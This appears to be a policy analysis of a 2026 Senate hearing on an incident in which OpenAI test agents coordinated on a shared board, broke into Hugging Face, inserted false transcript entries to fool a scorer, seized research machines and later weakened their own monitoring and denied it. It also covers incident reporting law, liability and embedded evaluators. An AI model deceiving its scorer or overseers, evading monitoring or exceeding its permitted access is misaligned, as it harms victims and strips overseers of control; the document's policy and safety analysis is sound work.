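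OpenAI's public response did not address such questions. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The statement was also the company's response to Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, who had asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Hawley's deadline fell a day after the hearing, so his subcommittee would question Painter before OpenAI's answers were due.

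In early September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would direct a federal standards agency to write guidelines for using agents securely, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and 42 attorneys general opened a broader inquiry. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September, where a researcher who had investigated the attack was due to speak.

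Most of the letters to OpenAI focused on the company's conduct. On the eve of the hearing, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, recommended a broader inquiry in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which urged the government to examine systemic failures in order to establish meaningful regulation. This was sound advice, because even complete answers from OpenAI would not explain how one vendor's tests had let several companies' models onto the internet.

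## What Painter told the Senate on 30 September 2026

Painter was one of five witnesses who testified under oath on a single panel that Wednesday afternoon. Hawley had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he declined, and nobody else from the company testified. An OpenAI spokesperson said the invitation had arrived the previous Friday, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). No witness could speak for OpenAI on the points where it disagrees with METR, which had investigated part of the attack.

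### The aim of the written testimony

Painter opens by arguing that, as interest in and concern about AI rise, policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". The testimony then covers the attack, the industry as a whole, and future incidents.

Other witnesses spent more time on the future. In his five-minute talk, Kokotajlo guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate all of AI research by the end of 2028. Liu reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots".

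Painter's aim suits METR, whose best evidence is a record of what agents did. But that evidence gets more limited with each of the three subjects. For the attack, METR had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. For the industry, it relied heavily on what companies chose to disclose, much of it from Anthropic. For future incidents, there is no direct evidence yet, though past incidents can inform a judgement.

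### The figures Painter gave

Painter's spoken account of the attack, as Liu reports it, mostly matches METR's August report.

| Subject | Painter at the hearing, according to Liu | METR's August report |
|---|---|---|
| Agents launched | About 10,000 | Tens of thousands |
| Agents on the message board | Roughly 1,200 | About 1,200 |
| Messages and files | More than 70,000 | Over 70,000 |
| Agents in the attack | Approximately 700 | Roughly 700, on a broad definition |
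| Concealment | Days of attempts, including interference with logs | Many attempts, with false entries in at least 96 transcripts |

Only the first row shows a real conflict. "Tens of thousands" normally means at least 20,000, so the two figures differ by a factor of two or more. Liu paraphrases Painter here. Painter may have misspoken, Liu may have misheard "tens of thousands", or Painter may have been counting only some of the agents. New data seems the least likely explanation, since the other figures had not changed. The August report is the better source because the investigators wrote it themselves and had time to check it.

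The more agents OpenAI launched, the smaller the share that used the board or joined the attack. If it launched 10,000, the shares would be 12% and 7%. If it launched 20,000, they would be 6% and 3.5%.

METR found that over 90% of the agents already on the board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack. This share is a better guide to how willing agents were to misbehave than either set of percentages, because an agent that never found the board had little chance to join. It also does not depend on how many agents OpenAI launched.

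METR's count of 700 includes agents that only helped to compromise Hugging Face. Liu reports that Painter described the agents as having participated in the compromise, which could suggest that each of them broke into a server.

Even so, Painter's number was more accurate than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo told the senators that afternoon that the "Swarm" that attacked Hugging Face was "about a thousand strong", a figure LaCasse repeats in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. That figure is well above METR's count of attackers and somewhat below its count of agents on the board, so it may be a rough figure for the whole group.

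### "Just an offshoot"

Liu quoted Painter as saying that the Hugging Face hack was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". Out of context, this could sound like a claim that the agents wanted power or had plans beyond the test.

METR's findings suggest that the agents had a much narrower aim, which was to get past the scorer. Cotra, one of the investigators, called their efforts to do so "multiple ambitious R&D workstreams", in a passage quoted by Platformer. The efforts were ambitious in how much engineering the agents were prepared to do to get a passing score.

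The agents were already working on ways to fool the scorer before the mass attack on Hugging Face began, which supports Painter's account. METR's analysis of why agents joined also supports it, since the most common motive METR found was learning about the scorer.

The word "just" is too strong, though. By the afternoon of 11 July, Hugging Face accounted for more than half the activity on the board, and the 700 participants equal well over half the number of agents that ever used the board. It was probably the main thing some of them did.

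OpenAI would probably have objected to the remark as well, because it put more weight on the search for solutions. A senator who heard only Painter would not have known that the motive was disputed.

### Who the agents were hiding from

Painter also told the senators that the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to conceal it. That is accurate, but "conceal" suggests hiding from people, and METR found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer.

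"Attempts" is a fair word for most of the tampering, but some agents succeeded in adding false entries to their transcripts.

TechSpot notes the limits on METR's investigation. Painter could speak with authority about the week of the attack, but he had to rely on OpenAI for much of his information about what came before and after.

### Patterns across the industry

METR's main evidence of a wider pattern before July was its study of agents at four companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarizes the result as a warning that agents could "plausibly" start a minimal rogue deployment.

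The attack on Hugging Face only partly supports that warning. OpenAI had deliberately launched the agents that carried it out, but had not authorised their communication or their break-ins. The attack is strong evidence that agents will work together far outside their instructions, but weaker evidence that they can keep themselves running in secret.

LaCasse reports that the witnesses "mostly agreed" that the most advanced AI systems would outgrow their developers' ability to control them. This was not a METR finding. In May, METR had warned of a growing risk but did not predict that developers would lose control.

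### What Painter recommended

Painter called for more public disclosure about what the most advanced models can do and about incidents involving them, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

Liu reports that Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers do not know the full scale of agent incidents because many may never become public. Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about industry transparency and legislative options for sharing information and reporting incidents, according to Roll Call.

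The recommendation goes beyond METR's July proposal, reported by The Decoder, that companies track incidents systematically. A company could track incidents without showing its records to anyone, much as OpenAI documented the Medicare breach about four weeks before telling Australia.

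## Disclosure and outside investigation as ways to anticipate incidents

Painter wanted both capabilities and incidents made public. Before July 2026, outsiders knew less about incidents than about capabilities. People following the field knew that OpenAI's models could hack, but not that its agents had been leaving notes for one another since May.

### Publishing what models can do

When companies release a model, they usually describe its abilities in a system card. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove most of the attack, so no release prompted a system card for it. Toner (2026), in *Helen Toner*, calls this a blind spot in policy, because the White House now expects companies to test models before release but gives little attention to how they use unreleased ones. Toner suggests running the same tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models inside each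 company.

A report of this kind at the end of June could have revealed that OpenAI had an unreleased model on the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Hacking scores alone would have added little, because the attack depended more on how OpenAI ran the test, with reduced safeguards and a software store shared by agents that were supposed to be isolated. Capability disclosures would therefore need to cover the safeguards around a model as well as its scores.

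Some of the most useful information may never appear in a test result. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. If the reports are right, a quarterly table of scores would not have included that warning.

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game them. Cotra still favours openness, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they cannot inspect. This is a good argument for publishing the evidence behind a safety claim, but it only weakly supports publishing more test scores.

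According to LaCasse, Kokotajlo went further at the hearing, asking Congress to make companies disclose their incident logs, how much computing power they devote to alignment and control research, and information that would help outsiders predict how fast AI can improve itself.

### Publishing incidents

In August, House Democrats had to ask OpenAI for basic facts about the incident, and their questions could roughly serve as an incident form. In the letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, they asked when the agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems, whether OpenAI noticed before or after Hugging Face did, and when the activity fully stopped. They also asked for each model's name and version, because public accounts had left it unclear whether there were two models or two versions of one. A standard report could answer all of these questions in a page. Including METR's scales for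 overreach and deceptiveness would add how far the agent knowingly went and what it did to avoid detection.

Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI*, wants developers to also preserve logs and agents' transcripts after an incident "rather than being allowed to reset them". OpenAI wiped the message board on 6 July, which shows why such a rule is needed.

The developer would have to write the report, since usually nobody else has the logs, but it should send different versions to victims, governments and the public at different times. A victim needs to know at once so it can change its passwords. A government can reasonably wait a few days for a fuller account, and the public version may have to wait until the security holes are fixed. In the Medicare case, OpenAI handled notifying the victim badly.

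In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. If OpenAI had reported this within 15 days, it would have been public by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The report would have been news, since even Cotra still did not expect such teamwork in late July. Other developers could then have checked whether their own isolated agents shared any software.

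It is less clear that a report would have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had the information and let its tests continue. Publishing it would have helped only if outside pressure had made OpenAI more careful or if a potential victim had taken precautions.

Hugging Face might have done so. One of OpenAI's agents used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, eight weeks before agents found the credentials that started the July attack. But OpenAI disclosed the May case only in August. There is no public evidence that the company knew about the case at the time, so it may have been unable to report it sooner.

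### What the law already required

Toner wrote in July that no existing policy on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to alert the public or even a government. That claim is right about the public but doubtful about governments.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Who receives the report | Deadline | Did it cover the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Arguably, under one clause |
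| New York's RAISE Act | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | The state | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but with no fines before August 2026 | The European AI Office | "Without undue delay"; five days for serious cyber breaches under a voluntary code | Possibly for GPT-5.6 Sol, probably not for the research model |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers only events far worse than the July attack. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to events that could kill or seriously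 injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

The clause that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents put false entries in their transcripts because they expected its scorer to read them, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. Those facts fit most of the clause, but OpenAI could argue that agents trying to pass a test do not demonstrate a catastrophic risk. California could answer that the law's list of such risks includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The takeover of OpenAI's research machines on 19 July looks more like a catastrophic risk, but there is less public evidence that it involved deception.

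Even a report filed on time might have come too late. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had broken into its software store. If that had counted as a critical safety incident, the California deadline would have been 20 July, a week after Hugging Face ended the attack. New York's definition of an incident largely follows California's, but its 72-hour deadline would have been 8 July, two days before the agents found the Hugging Face credentials. That would have left a state office very little time to read a report and act on it.

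California exempts these reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. The law does address internal use, the blind spot Toner described, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it. But the developers write those assessments themselves, and the public does not see them.

In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents. The EU AI Act defines these mainly by harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and the theft of a company's source code fits that list poorly. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits better because it specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the act generally exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. That would exclude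 the research model, so the duty to report the attack would, oddly, depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran only about 35 of the 700 attacking agents.

None of these three laws makes the developer tell the victim. Data-protection law usually requires the organisation that held the data to report a breach, but this works only if that organisation has noticed the breach, and Services Australia had not. At the federal level, the United States has the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which LaCasse describes as a voluntary testing regime that several heads of AI companies have signed.

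OpenAI's own September proposal calls for written notice when a model bypasses security controls, even if nobody is hurt. It would have covered more incidents than any of these laws, probably including the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

### Investigations by outsiders

The August inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of the full investigations METR had proposed in July. METR said so explicitly, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes.

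Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the attack. They propose a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony and could work with groups such as METR. Carson similarly wants auditors to have guaranteed access in partnership with government examiners. These proposals address the main weakness of the August inquiry, which was that OpenAI set the limits.

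A more preventive House bill would have the Commerce Department accredit independent auditors to check the security of the most powerful models, and would create a post in the department to oversee AI security, according to a Reuters story on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. An auditor who looked at OpenAI's test environment in June might well have noticed that isolated agents shared a software store, but an auditor who checked only the models could have missed it.

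Investigations are slower than audits. METR published its findings four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI. At that pace, an inquiry that began when staff saw the message board in late May would have produced findings in late June, in time to warn people. One that began after the alert of 27 June would have produced them around 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended. Investigators would therefore have to take small incidents seriously, and there are many. METR had already listed 44 by May, none involving a message board shared by hundreds of agents.

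More money should help. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, and it listed investigating AI incidents among the uses. This is a very large increase, since METR had recently estimated that each of its main lines of work needed about $5 million a year.

Trust will be harder to secure. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned with AI risk. Gyges complains instead that METR is too close to the companies. An evaluator could have both problems, and although the first would push it to exaggerate risks and the second to play them down, the two biases would not reliably cancel out. If a public body chose the investigators and made companies cooperate,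 evaluators would at least have less reason to please the companies.

### Secrets, security and the incentive not to look

Companies have a fair claim to confidentiality over how they train their models. California's law sensibly lets them remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they must publish, as long as they explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule could work for incident reports if a regulator had the right to see the full version.

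The security objection is stronger. Transcripts of a break-in can contain working methods and stolen passwords, so publishing OpenAI's logs in full would be reckless. Sharing them with outsiders also creates another place from which they could be stolen. METR admits that its own security incidents this year left some sensitive model output accessible in principle, though it believes the attackers did not access any. Models may also read published reports. The July agents had read the ExploitGym paper and planned around the checks it described, so a detailed account of how an agent fooled a monitor could help later agents do the same. For these reasons, public reports should leave out methods, but they can still give the date, the victim, the model and the damage.

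The most serious objection is that a duty to report may discourage companies from looking. California's reporting deadline, for example, starts running only when a developer discovers an incident. A company that searches its old transcripts may create legal duties, bad headlines and lawsuits that it could avoid by never looking. Anthropic's large share of the public cases on METR's list shows how openness can make a company look worse than its rivals.

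But one company's disclosure can also lead others to look harder for incidents of their own. OpenAI's admission, rather than a reporting duty, prompted Anthropic to search its hacking tests in July, and Meta then found similar cases of its own, according to the Center for AI Safety.

A good rule would therefore require companies to keep and search their logs, and would punish concealment more severely than the incident itself. Carson cites airlines as a model for mandatory reporting. American aviation also has a confidential system, run by NASA, that usually lets pilots avoid a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional violations. Something similar could work for AI companies, though they should still have to tell the victim.

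### What companies disclosed after the hearing

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public heard about many of them four or five months late. Still, OpenAI had disclosed far fewer cases before July. The 19 cases don't show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose what to publish. They may be concentrated in May and June because its agents were at their worst then, or because OpenAI searched those months most thoroughly.

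Outsiders had already found activity that OpenAI had not disclosed. In mid-September, The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that OpenAI's models had hijacked a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups said the agents had used at least 10 other undisclosed sites. Outsiders can use public traces like these to check a company's account, but the traces don't show what agents do inside the company, where the takeover of 19 July happened.

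In a 6 October post on AI systems that could cover up their misbehaviour, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record and display what agents do as critical to security. This would presumably mean keeping agents away from their own logs and tightly limiting who can change the monitoring. The recommendation also matters for incident reporting, because an agent that can alter a log can corrupt any report based on it.

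Two weeks later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. It deserves credit for publishing the cases anyway. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment and found a number of new weaknesses. Voluntary disclosure worked well in this case, as OpenAI had chosen to give them access.

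### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

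The three researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. The two accounts may partly describe the same events, since talking to METR could be part of a researcher's job and still break a rule about what to share. But the dismissals could do harm even if OpenAI applied its rules correctly, because they give employees a reason to tell outside investigators less. Investigators depend on employees to learn which records exist and which questions to ask.

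California's law forbids retaliation against safety staff who report certain serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who have the power to act. It does not protect staff who report to a private evaluator such as METR. If Congress wants outside investigations to work, it should protect employees who speak to approved investigators.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

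METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It published its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November. In May, METR had reviewed the equivalent research section of Anthropic's February report, so these reviews are becoming regular. But they appear two or three months after the reports, which is slow when companies release new models so often.

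ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. METR published its own assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic the same day. The assessment provided the kind of information about capabilities that Painter had asked for, but Anthropic's redactions limit how far outsiders can check it.

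## Liability, safety standards and competition with China

Public incident reports would warn people about AI agents but would not compensate people they harm. At the 30 September hearing, Hawley wanted to make AI companies pay for such harm. The witnesses alongside Painter proposed other measures, including placing outside evaluators inside the companies and improving water utilities' defences. Several senators worried about falling behind China.

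### Hawley's product analogy

Hawley argued that an AI agent is a product, so its maker should be responsible for the damage it does. His examples, in Roll Call, were an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room and one that shuts down a bank. Liu quotes the argument as "if you break it, you pay for it".

He had already put the idea into a bill, the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced in 2025 with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It would class AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over them. Senator Hawley's office argues in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* that this would encourage companies to design systems safely instead of rushing them to market. The bill text, published by the U.S. Senate, would create a federal right to sue and has separate sections on the liability of developers and of deployers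 (those who put a system to use).

The analogy fits the July attack imperfectly because product liability law mainly covers companies that sell or supply a product. Hugging Face had not bought an agent from OpenAI, and most of the attacking agents ran on a research model not meant for release. OpenAI was more like a chemical company whose experiment leaks into a neighbour's well than the maker of a faulty car. The analogy works better when an agent run by a customer breaks into a third company.

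### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill aimed specifically at hacking by AI agents. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. A Chinese-language news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the most detail:

- An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.
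- A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could take both to court.

The liability would be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy said that executives might even go to prison.

Roll Call, writing just before the announcement, describes the developer's part as liability for reckless design. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, while a company can be negligent without ever noticing the risk, if it should have. 葉's version is closer to negligence and would be much easier to prove in court.

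Neither version of the bill would impose strict liability in the legal sense, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, although Krishnan describes Hawley as pushing for "strict developer liability".

OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. Under the operator clause, a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI knew its agents would do this sort of damage. That would be hard, because OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. The developer clause fits much better. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, since it was running ExploitGym to measure how well they did it. The two sides would argue over whether its precautions were reasonable.

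The phrase "should have known" would also give companies less reason to avoid looking for problems, because a company could not escape liability simply by never testing its agents for hacking ability. But it is harder to defend in a criminal law, because someone could go to prison over a risk they had overlooked. Congress could reasonably keep the lower standard for lawsuits and require recklessness for crimes. Either way, the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so prosecutors could not use the bill against OpenAI over the July incident.

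### Whose intent?

The senators want to amend the hacking law because it was written with human hackers in mind. Its main offences require someone to access a computer intentionally without permission. Even the clauses about reckless damage require intentional access.

*AI models are escaping their cages*, an article from Representative Lieu's office, points out that a human who had done what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. That fairly describes the conduct, but a prosecutor also has to find a person with the required intent, and there was no obvious candidate in July.

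OpenAI's staff launched the agents and told them to attack test programs. Nobody has produced evidence that any employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. Staff saw warning signs and carried on, which suggests carelessness or recklessness, but neither counts as intentional access.

The facts fit the agents better. One wrote that it had permission to attack only the test target, and then many of them attacked Hugging Face. A note like that from a human defendant would be close to a confession. But an AI model is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it. A company can be guilty of crimes its employees commit at work, but an AI agent is not an employee.

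Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that criminal law has a place, but warned that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws written for human perpetrators.

The gap in the law arises when the agent chooses the victim. When a person deliberately uses an agent to break into a computer, as in the attack on the water utility in Monterrey, that person's intent is enough.

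### Negligence

Ohm was more optimistic about civil law. He told the senators that existing negligence and product liability claims and laws against unfair or deceptive business practices could apply to AI. He praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, as flexible enough for new situations. But he also told Liu that the courts would produce "a lot of confusing case law" and that a clear statute would be better.

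In a negligence case, the court asks whether OpenAI owed the victim a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach caused a loss that the law compensates. The court does not need to determine what the agents intended.

The evidence that OpenAI fell short is strong. Its staff had warnings in May and June, yet the company restarted its hacking tests two days after finding a break-in, without the usual classifiers or chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI could answer that it had closed the security gaps it knew about, and that other developers had also let agents onto the internet by mistake. The second answer is weak because a mistake can be careless even if it is common in the industry.

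It is harder to say whether the law would compensate Hugging Face. Courts award damages much more readily for injuries and broken property than for purely financial losses caused by a stranger. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled that local businesses could not recover money they lost because of a huge gas leak. Hugging Face's costs were probably mostly for staff time, replacing credentials and repairing its security. It could argue that an intrusion into its servers damaged its property, but it might not win. OpenAI could also try to shift part of the blame to whoever left working credentials exposed on the internet.

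According to LaCasse, Ohm suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to give consumers a new right to sue developers and deployers for damages when an agent commits a cyberattack. The act already lets victims sue someone who has violated it, but such suits would again face the problem of intent. It also expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. Congress would have to change or work around that exclusion to hold a developer responsible for designing an agent carelessly.

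### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the victim would only have to show that OpenAI's agents caused the harm, and OpenAI could not avoid liability by proving that it had been careful. Negligence is harder to prove in practice because the best evidence of carelessness is usually in the company's own files.

Ohm proposed strict liability only for the worst outcomes. LaCasse mentions serious physical injury and death, and Liu adds damage to critical infrastructure. Strict liability would probably not cover the July attack, since it injured nobody and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the way a power grid is. Hugging Face would have to rely on the new right to sue that Ohm proposed.

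Courts already apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and a judge might treat testing hacking agents without safeguards the same way. OpenAI could reply that ordinary care, such as giving each agent its own software store, would have made the test safe. This would help OpenAI argue against strict liability, but it would come close to admitting negligence.

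| Legal route | What someone must prove | How the July attack fits |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law today | A person intentionally accessed a computer without permission | Badly, because no human is known to have chosen the target |
| Negligence | Carelessness caused a loss that the law compensates | Strong evidence of carelessness, but doubtful compensation |
| Ohm's strict liability | An agent caused serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure | Probably not covered |
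| Developer clause of the Hawley and Murphy bill, as 葉 describes it | Poor precautions, and a developer that knew or should have known the agent could hack | Well, though not for a retroactive prosecution |

Ohm's limit is sensible because companies need to test whether their models can hack, and strict liability for every minor intrusion might discourage such tests. But no kind of liability can do much about a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and a damages award comes after the harm.

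### Hobbhahn's case for evaluators inside the companies

Hobbhahn focused on preventing harm. His main recommendation was to require embedded evaluations, in which qualified outside researchers work inside a company with an employee's access and test its models throughout development.

His organisation, Apollo Research, had made the argument the day before in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. In July, OpenAI's monitors did not cover every use of its models.

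A second Apollo Research post, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists four claims a developer should be able to make about whether its models try to subvert it. Embedded evaluators might check these claims, and OpenAI would have had trouble making several of them.

| Claim a developer should be able to make | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training rewarded at least one agent for a break-in |
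| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | Kokotajlo said the models had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | Agents took control of research machines on 19 July |
| Someone would detect subversive reasoning | Agents discussed cheating openly, but no monitor was reading |

The second row is the most worrying, because the good test scores were falsely reassuring. An evaluator who could read training transcripts in May would have been more likely to find the problem than one who saw only the scores. But OpenAI's own staff found part of the problem that month and did not stop the tests. So an embedded evaluator would need the power to halt a test, or at least to warn someone outside the company.

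Leading companies promised such access in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore what they find. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit from a law requiring them, but its argument still fits the facts of July well.

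Hobbhahn also asked Congress to require better monitoring and control of agents, and to help make AI training as predictable as other kinds of engineering. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he argues that capabilities are outpacing alignment. He cites a test in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. The test measures capability but not progress in alignment.

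### Readable reasoning

Hobbhahn's remaining request was that developers keep their models' chains of thought readable. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He explained that the previous year researchers had seen one OpenAI model produce reasoning that was not entirely in English and that they could not fully understand. 葉 reports his reply as a warning about the next 12 months, which reverses its meaning.

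Hobbhahn said that researchers had no reliable technical way to monitor such systems. They could train other models to translate, but he called this "very brittle". METR's experience supports his view, since GPT-5.6 Sol produced excuses for some of the July agents even when its input was plain English.

Readable reasoning also matters for liability. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. In July, the agents' own writing was the clearest evidence that they knew they were out of bounds. Without it, OpenAI could have called the attack a mistake by confused software, and outsiders would have struggled to disprove that.

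A legal requirement would be difficult to write, however, because a regulator can check that a company keeps its logs but would find it harder to check that a readable chain of thought fully explains the model's actions.

### Kokotajlo's case for slowing down

The first of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was transparency. He compared METR's six days at OpenAI to visiting Jurassic Park to investigate one worker's death without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

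His second recommendation went further than any other witness's reported proposal. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. The companies could use the rest for safety research and useful products, and lower their prices.

Kokotajlo wants to slow the automation of AI research because he expects people to lose track of it. In his account, humans who now manage AI workers would become more like a board of directors, relying on explanations that the AI systems write. Meanwhile, models are getting better at recognising tests and at hacking, and their reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

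Such a cap would at least be measurable, but a company could get round it by relabelling research as product development, so inspectors would need detailed access to what the computers were doing. Kokotajlo's own check is whether progress towards automated research slows at the two companies. A slowdown would be better evidence than a promise, although it would take time to show.

### Gaudette and the water utilities

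Gaudette, who spoke for the people who have to withstand attacks, told senators that AI is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial equipment, but not necessarily inventing new ones. According to 葉, the attacker in the Monterrey case tried to log in more than 2,800 times.

Many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly. Gaudette asked Congress to update the laws on sharing information about cyberattacks and to give utilities a clearer federal contact during an attack.

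These proposals are modest, but they would help against any attacker, including a criminal or a foreign government with its own model. They also do not burden American AI developers, so the worry about competition with China does not apply. Changing the default passwords was enough in Monterrey, but it would have helped less against July's agents, which found working credentials that others had left exposed.

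### Mandatory tests or a "morally binding" pledge

Senator Blumenthal used the hearing to promote the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a testing bill that he and Hawley had introduced a year earlier. The bill would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to Roll Call, the programme would assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, foreign adversaries using an AI system as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market.

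That list is too broad for one testing programme. Engineers can test whether an agent escapes from a sandbox, but they can't test in a laboratory whether a model will damage the labour market. Congress would do better to start with loss of control and hacking, and to make sure the tests cover models that companies use only internally.

Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

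The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, the day before the hearing, President Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met AI executives, several of whom signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump called it "morally binding". The document makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and describes "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt.

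The government cannot directly enforce a moral obligation. Senator Kim said at the hearing that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and that he wanted to be sure they were not "empty declarations". The pledge could still matter in court. If a company publicly promised audits and did not carry them out, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the promise as deceptive under the law Ohm had recommended using.

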